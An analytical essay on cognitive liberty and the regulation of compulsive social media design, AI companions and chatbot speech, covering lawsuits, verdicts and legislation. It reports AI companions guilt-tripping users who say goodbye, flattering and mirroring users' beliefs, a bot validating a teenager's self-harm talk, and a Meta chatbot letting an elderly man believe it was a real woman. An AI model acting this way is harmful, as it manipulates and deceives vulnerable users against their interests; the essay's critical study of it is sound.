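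In January 2026 ByteDance handed control of TikTok's American app to a joint venture whose investors include Oracle, and kept a stake of just under 20 per cent. The change should reduce any danger from Chinese influence over what Americans see. It does much less to reduce compulsive use, because the new owners have the same commercial reasons to hold people's attention.

### Unfair practices and the limits of consent

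Farahany's proposal that the Federal Trade Commission pursue compulsive, harmful designs fits the existing legal test for unfair practices fairly well. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended harm. "Cannot reasonably avoid" is also a lower bar than the "exceedingly difficult" in Farahany's strict test for manipulation, so her proposal would cover designs that the manipulation test would not.

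The Federal Trade Commission has already acted against manipulative interfaces, though mostly where people lost money. Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC* describes settlements in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million over children's and teenagers' privacy and purchases that players had not authorised. Amazon made customers who wanted to cancel Prime go through four pages, six clicks and 15 options, a process it internally called the Iliad Flow. According to the University of Chicago's computer science department, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. Manikandan notes that Amazon had accused the commission of enforcing a ban on deceptive design that was not in the law.

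Compulsive use would be harder to prosecute. The Instagram user has lost time, and knows what a notification is. The commission would have to persuade a court that lost time or distress is a substantial injury, and that users cannot reasonably avoid it even though the settings menu has an off-switch. In another class, *The Law That Kept Getting Blocked* (2026), Farahany adds that the commission works mainly through lawsuits, and that the technology has often changed by the time a case ends. Britain's data protection regulator, by contrast, can update its Children's Code, which since 2021 has told services likely to be used by children to avoid nudge techniques. But she reports that platforms have mostly responded with new policies rather than new designs.

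Companies usually say in their defence that their users agreed. When Farahany's students interviewed people about social media, many described harm, but some also said "I consented" or "It's my responsibility", and none of them wanted to sue. Farahany asks whether responsibility for a product that learns its users' vulnerabilities should fall on the individual. It is a good question, because people click "I agree" before the system has learned anything about them, when nobody can yet know which of their weaknesses it will find. Agreeing to open an account also doesn't mean agreeing to every later effort to keep them online.

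American regulators have relied on this kind of consent before. In the 1990s the trade commission expected companies to publish privacy policies and consumers to choose accordingly, and many legal scholars have since documented how that approach failed. Better information is also unlikely to be enough. UChicago CS describes research in which knowing about deceptive designs did not reliably protect people from them. This finding also counts against Farahany's manipulation meter, unless the platform lets people change the feed when the needle reaches red. She wants such controls, including a simple switch from personalised recommendations to whatever is popular in the region.

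UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Two years earlier, Farahany had cited UNESCO's work as a sign that governments were moving towards common principles. The recommendation does not bind states, and because it covers neurotechnology, it is unlikely to do much about notifications or autoplay.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Juries considered some of these questions before regulators did. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google, which owns YouTube. She started using YouTube at six and was using Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok by 14. She said that infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and like counts had addicted her and caused depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

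Her lawyers challenged the design of the products, not the posts she had seen. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, but an appeals court had already held in *Lemmon v. Snap* that it does not protect them from claims about how they built the product. Her lawyers could then argue that safer designs were available, such as autoplay that is off by default or an off-switch for infinite scroll. Much the same comparison between a product and a safer alternative would improve Farahany's test.

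On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent. American University's *What Does the Meta and YouTube Ruling Mean for the Future* (2026) reports that jurors faulted them for designs that foster compulsive use and for failing to warn users adequately. The Rip Current's *The Verdict That Could End Social Media as We Know It* (2026), a podcast episode with Farahany, puts the damages at $3 million compensatory and $3 million punitive, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30.

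Someone can be negligent without intending to hurt anyone. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, but malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. The law therefore already has a standard between an honest mistake and an intent to injure.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found Meta liable under the state's Unfair Practices Act and, Iowa PBS reported, ordered it to pay $375 million. The case resembles a state version of Farahany's proposal in that the jury found Meta had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. But much of it concerned misleading statements and what Meta had concealed about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The verdict shows that unfair-practice law can reach a social media company, but it is less informative about whether compulsion alone would be enough.

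One jury's finding about K.G.M. also cannot show how these features affect people in general. Farahany acknowledges that it is slow, expensive and uncertain to prove that a specific feature harmed a specific child. She only partly accepts the comparison with tobacco litigation, because tobacco causes physical disease with clear biological markers, while the effects of social media are psychological and vary from person to person. She expected appeals of both verdicts, mainly over Section 230 and free speech.

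Legislation has also had some success. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act in September 2025. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a group that supports such laws.

### Incentives or market power

Farahany told Spivey that people cannot fix this by themselves. She wants better design, laws that reward it and penalties for companies that fail to provide it, but does not favour banning devices. Lawsuits may already be supplying the penalties. A $6 million award is trivial to Meta or Google, but Poynter cites a count of more than 3,000 similar suits pending in California, and the same award in each would total more than $18 billion. *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026), published by a Harvard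 law journal, argues in its title for charging companies.

Courtney Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (2026), she shares Farahany's concern for cognitive liberty but traces the threat to a few corporations that own the infrastructure, the data and the products people use. In her view, these corporations have little reason to respect anyone's mind because they can make leaving impractical, and voluntary ethical commitments cannot change that. She would separate ownership of core AI models from ownership of the platforms that distribute them.

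Some antitrust scholars make a similar argument about social media. The Regulatory Review's *Detoxifying Addictive Tech* (2024) summarises work by Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, who argue that large platforms face too little competition to have a reason to make their products safer. They expect users with more choice to move to safer platforms.

This would work if people chose platforms the way they choose cars. But when use is compulsive, what people choose differs from what they would like to choose, so the most gripping app may win. TikTok was a successful new competitor, and Instagram and YouTube responded by adding short-video feeds. Aza Raskin said in his proto.life interview with Farahany that anyone who can name the race companies are in can predict the result. Breaking up Meta would put more companies in the race for attention and might make each more desperate to win.

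Radsch's diagnosis explains more convincingly why companies won't change voluntarily and why users find it hard to leave. But Farahany's approach addresses compulsive design more directly, because a penalty for harmful features applies to large and small companies alike. Besides competition, Radsch wants any system that serves as a personal assistant, adviser or companion to owe its user a legal duty of loyalty, ahead of advertisers and owners. A company under that duty could not defend a feature by pointing out that it kept people talking.

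## Chatbots, AI companions and free speech

In her June 2023 essay on generative AI, Farahany warned that convincing machine-written text could exploit people's cognitive biases and distort the beliefs behind their decisions. She thought it critical to notice how a chatbot's answers influenced her own thinking. But the danger she described was mostly bad information, and she wanted new tools to detect factual distortions.

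Many people now use chatbots for company as well as information. An AI companion simulates a friend, partner or therapist. *Regulating AI Companions* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that nearly three in four American teenagers have used one and half use one regularly. A companion can deeply affect someone without making false claims about the outside world, so fact-checking offers little protection.

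### Losing track of what is real

An essay published by CAFE, a legal commentary and podcast company, applies cognitive liberty to AI companions. Farahany probably wrote it, since she is a CAFE contributor and the essay uses her terms, but this is unconfirmed. It dates from shortly after September 2025, since it discusses a California law signed that month as new.

The author distinguishes companions from persuasion, which changes people's minds, and from manipulation, which exploits their biases. Companions "appear to dissolve" a user's basic ability to tell what is real from what is simulated, which psychologists call reality-testing. Someone who believes a falsehood can still weigh evidence against it, but losing reality-testing makes a person unable to weigh evidence reliably.

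If companions do this, they expose a gap in Farahany's test for manipulation, which is whether people can still act on desires they endorse. A man who thinks a chatbot is a woman in love with him may still act on his desires with great determination. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive deficits, packed a suitcase and left his home in New Jersey to meet someone he thought was a young woman in New York. Nothing stopped him from doing what he wanted, but he didn't know that she was a Meta chatbot.

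The teenagers in the CAFE essay fit its description less well. One, whom the essay calls Nina, attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app, and wrote that "those ai bots made me feel loved". She evidently knew they were bots. People also grieve for characters in novels without thinking they are real, although those characters, unlike chatbots, can't reply. Nina's attachment may have been dangerous, but it isn't evidence that she could no longer tell software from a person.

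A third possibility is that a companion slowly weakens someone's judgement about other things. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that chatbots trained on consumers' preferences tend to flatter users and mirror their beliefs. When someone is starting to have delusions, a companion that always agrees removes an ordinary check on those beliefs. This is a plausible route to the harm the essay describes, but individual tragedies can't show how common it is. People who are already losing touch with reality may also be more likely to seek out a companion.

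### The Character.AI lawsuits

The essay relies on three families' lawsuits against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or borrowed characters. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. The parents of Juliana Peralta, who was 13, sued in Colorado in September 2025. Parvez reports in *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* that they alleged she told a bot called Hero "almost daily" that she was contemplating self-harm, and that it validated her despair. Nina's family brought the third case, in New York.

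The CAFE essay blames the product's design for much of this. The product offered characters children already knew from anime, Harry Potter and Marvel films. The bots used emojis and typos, varied how long they took to reply, and mirrored the user's emotions. These choices made the bots seem more like people, and the author suspects that the company tailored them to known psychological weaknesses. If so, that would be important evidence of what the company knew, but no court has found this.

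Character.AI denied responsibility for Setzer's death, attributing it to his existing mental health conditions and circumstances at home. It also claimed that the First Amendment and Section 230 protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed. Bambauer stresses in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that the judge declined to treat the output as speech only "at this stage in the litigation."

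The CAFE essay predicted that the court would eventually have to decide the constitutional question, but it never did. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed the suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Character.AI had already changed its product by then, and The 74 reports that it limits its companions to users aged 18 or older.

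### What companions do when people say goodbye

What happens when a user tries to leave is better evidence about design. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of chat records, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations included a farewell, as did more than half of the longest conversations. A company can therefore often detect when a user means to leave.

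The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to the six most-downloaded companion apps. Before each goodbye, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a four-exchange conversation. In the 2025 working paper, the apps answered 43 per cent of the farewells with one of six emotional tactics, although the percentage differs between versions of the paper. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the character had supposedly just taken.

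In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times that amount may still be a short delay.

Of all the evidence on chatbots, this comes closest to what Farahany objects to. A goodbye shows what someone wants much more clearly than a pause before scrolling does, and few people would endorse staying in a conversation because it had annoyed them. Yet the replies pass her strict test, because closing the app is not exceedingly difficult and the company only wants the user's time. Comparing the design with an easier alternative would give a more sensible answer, since the company could have the character say goodbye.

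The EU AI Act already bans manipulative techniques even when nobody meant to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban does require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a chatbot message that guilts an adult into staying five more minutes would probably be lawful in Europe too.

### Chatbots that argue

Chatbots can change people's beliefs, the subject of Farahany's 2023 warning, and seem to do it mainly by making factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make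 their claims less accurate.

Farahany's test would not rule out persuading someone with a good argument, because that person can still act on the desires they endorse. It would be odd to call an argument manipulative just because it worked. If the argument relies on false claims, the wrong is deception, which her test handles badly for the same reason it struggles with the Disinformation Dozen. Her test would also allow an assistant to secretly argue against its user's views for months, although most people would object even if it failed to persuade them.

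Neither this study nor the goodbye experiments measured whether people became worse at telling the real from the simulated, so the CAFE essay's central claim remains largely untested.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

If a lawsuit over what a chatbot wrote succeeded, a court would be penalising the production of words, which in the United States raises a First Amendment question. Character.AI compared its output to a poem, a song or a video game. Garcia's side argued that the chatbot was a defective product. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), from the Tech Justice Law Project, describes this theory as an everyday kind of negligence claim.

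Two friend-of-the-court briefs supported constitutional protection. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued that a chatbot's answers result from human editorial decisions in training and design, and that courts have long protected such decisions. It added that protection does not depend on the medium. The Supreme Court has protected video games even though players help determine what happens in them, so interactivity alone can't disqualify a chatbot.

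The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argued instead that users have a right to receive information and to create it with tools such as chatbots. This is probably a stronger argument than FIRE's, which has to connect a particular reply with somebody's editorial choice, although no employee chose or saw that reply. The argument from users' rights does not need a human speaker. It also largely avoids the objection in the Center for Humane Technology's *What Would We Lose If Machines Had Legal "Speech"?* that machines have no conscience or accountability, because the rights belong to the person reading.

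The CAFE essay concedes much of this, saying that courts will probably find that AI output involves First Amendment interests and that the law tolerates a good deal of unpleasant influence. Facebook once altered nearly 700,000 users' feeds to change their moods, which was troubling but not illegal. Even a cult leader's speech is protected unless it amounts to fraud or incitement.

Farahany replies that the First Amendment presupposes freedom of thought, meaning the ability to receive information, evaluate it and respond. A teenager who can no longer tell a chatbot from a person may have lost the capacity that makes a right to information worth having. Even if, as Volokh and Bambauer argue, the right exists for the listener's benefit, it has less force when the listener can't use it.

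But the precedent cited for this, *Stanley v. Georgia*, is awkward. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that a man could keep obscene films at home. It rejected Georgia's claim that the state could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, writing that the constitutional heritage "rebels at the thought" of government control over minds. An argument that the state may restrict what people read because it is bad for their thinking resembles Georgia's. The essay would have to show that losing reality-testing is a different kind of injury from absorbing bad ideas, and so far there is little evidence for that.

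Cheong defends a middle position in Princeton CITP's *Balancing Free Speech & Safety* (2025). She observes that when courts protect institutions that host or select information, they nearly always do so for the sake of the public those institutions serve. She would treat AI the same way, judging both the technology and its regulation by whether they help people form and express ideas. This approach gives courts some reason to treat a research assistant differently from a companion chatbot that pleads with a child not to log off, but it also requires judges to decide which conversations help people think.

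The CAFE essay argues that power is dangerous. People write emails, translate and collaborate with AI, and a rule that some AI conversations deserve no protection would let officials examine all of them to identify the unprotected ones. Authoritarian governments would use the precedent against dissent. FIRE similarly argues that extending child-safety rules to adults' conversations with AI would erode adults' freedom to pursue knowledge.

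Farahany took a similar position in 2023, when she rejected freedom of thought as a justification for filtering the information people receive, even after discussing the Disinformation Dozen. Her position is consistent, because a censor interferes with thought at least as much as a liar does. But it limits what the right she advocates can achieve, because the state would have to regulate a chatbot's design without regulating what it writes, and the two are hard to separate. Autoplay can be regulated without regard to what the video shows, whereas a chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving does so entirely through words.

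### Which interests could justify regulation

If chatbot output is protected speech, courts will usually uphold a law restricting its content only if the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling state interest. In *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, Matthew Lawrence asks which interests might be strong enough to override a person's claim to cognitive liberty. Several of the interests he considers are close to cognitive liberty, though he does not argue that it is itself a compelling interest.

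The safest interest for a state to invoke is the protection of children, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly called minors' psychological wellbeing a compelling interest. Lawrence asks whether the Court's rationale, that children cannot protect themselves, might extend to vulnerable adults such as Wongbandue. Courts have long left gambling outside the First Amendment even though much of it is expressive, and he wonders whether an unstated interest in preventing behavioural addiction explains this. If so, a state might have a similar interest in other products shown to be addictive. He leaves open whether the state would have to wait for medicine to recognise the harm. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual did not list gambling or tobacco addiction until 1980.

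Lawrence also warns that a strong right to cognitive liberty could help companies. He calls this danger "cognitive Lochnerism", after *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of liberty. Companies that make AI companions would have sympathetic plaintiffs. De Freitas and colleagues cite evidence that companions relieve loneliness, and when Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users described something like grief. Farahany defines cognitive liberty to include using technology to change one's own mental experience, so an adult in that position could invoke the right.

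### Studies before release

The CAFE essay proposes remedies meant to produce knowledge without restricting speech. Companies would have to study the cognitive effects of AI that simulates relationships before releasing it to minors, and disclose the psychological techniques in their designs. The essay also calls for funding long-term research on developing minds. AI companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, but the author complains that these tests don't cover whether months of conversation harm a user's sense of reality or ability to form relationships.

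Such a modest programme is justified because nobody yet knows how often companions cause the harm in question. The studies would be difficult to design, since one lasting a few weeks would miss damage that builds up over a year, while a longer one would expose children to a product that the researchers suspect is harmful. Companies would also need to be required to publish, given Farahany's complaint that Meta kept its causal research on social media to itself.

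Compulsory disclosure also raises constitutional problems. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies report on the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material, because it forced them to express opinions. A rule requiring companies to disclose test results would be more likely to survive a challenge than one requiring them to judge whether their own characters are bad for children. The Federal Trade Commission has sought some of the same information without a new law, by asking companion developers how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers.

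The essay also criticises two pieces of legislation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large AI companies publish reports on how they will avoid catastrophic risks, as Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) explains. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause mass casualties (about 50 people or more) or $1 billion in damage. The essay objects that this overlooks the gradual erosion of people's autonomy. That is true, but SB 53 was meant for a different problem, and California dealt with AI companions separately.

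California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was enacted on 13 October 2025. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) calls it one of the first attempts to address people's relationships with AI companions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. The disclosure rule might have helped Wongbandue, but it would have done little for Nina, who already knew she was talking to a machine.

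Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. A week later, its supporters filed a ballot measure with much of the same wording, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the measure would prohibit companion chatbots for children in specified cases and let individuals sue. The measure goes well beyond the essay's remedies because it would restrict what children may hear before anyone has done the studies.

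The essay's author also criticises the federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced on 30 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harms including psychological anguish and distortion of a person's behaviour. It disclaims any regulation of expressive speech. The author calls this disclaimer a sleight of hand, because a court would still have to decide whether liability for a chatbot's words restricts speech. The criticism is sound, because Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by declaring that it does not arise.

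The author's other two criticisms are weaker. The first is that the bill lists symptoms, such as anguish, but leaves out the underlying damage to a person's ability to think. A jury can assess anguish from testimony and medical records, but there is no agreed way to measure the erosion of thought, and a law that required proof of it would probably help defendants. The second is that the bill doesn't define "reasonable care" for systems that simulate human connection, but negligence law seldom defines reasonable care in advance. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent had no such definition for infinite scroll, and a jury in a case about an AI companion could also ask whether the company had a safer design available.
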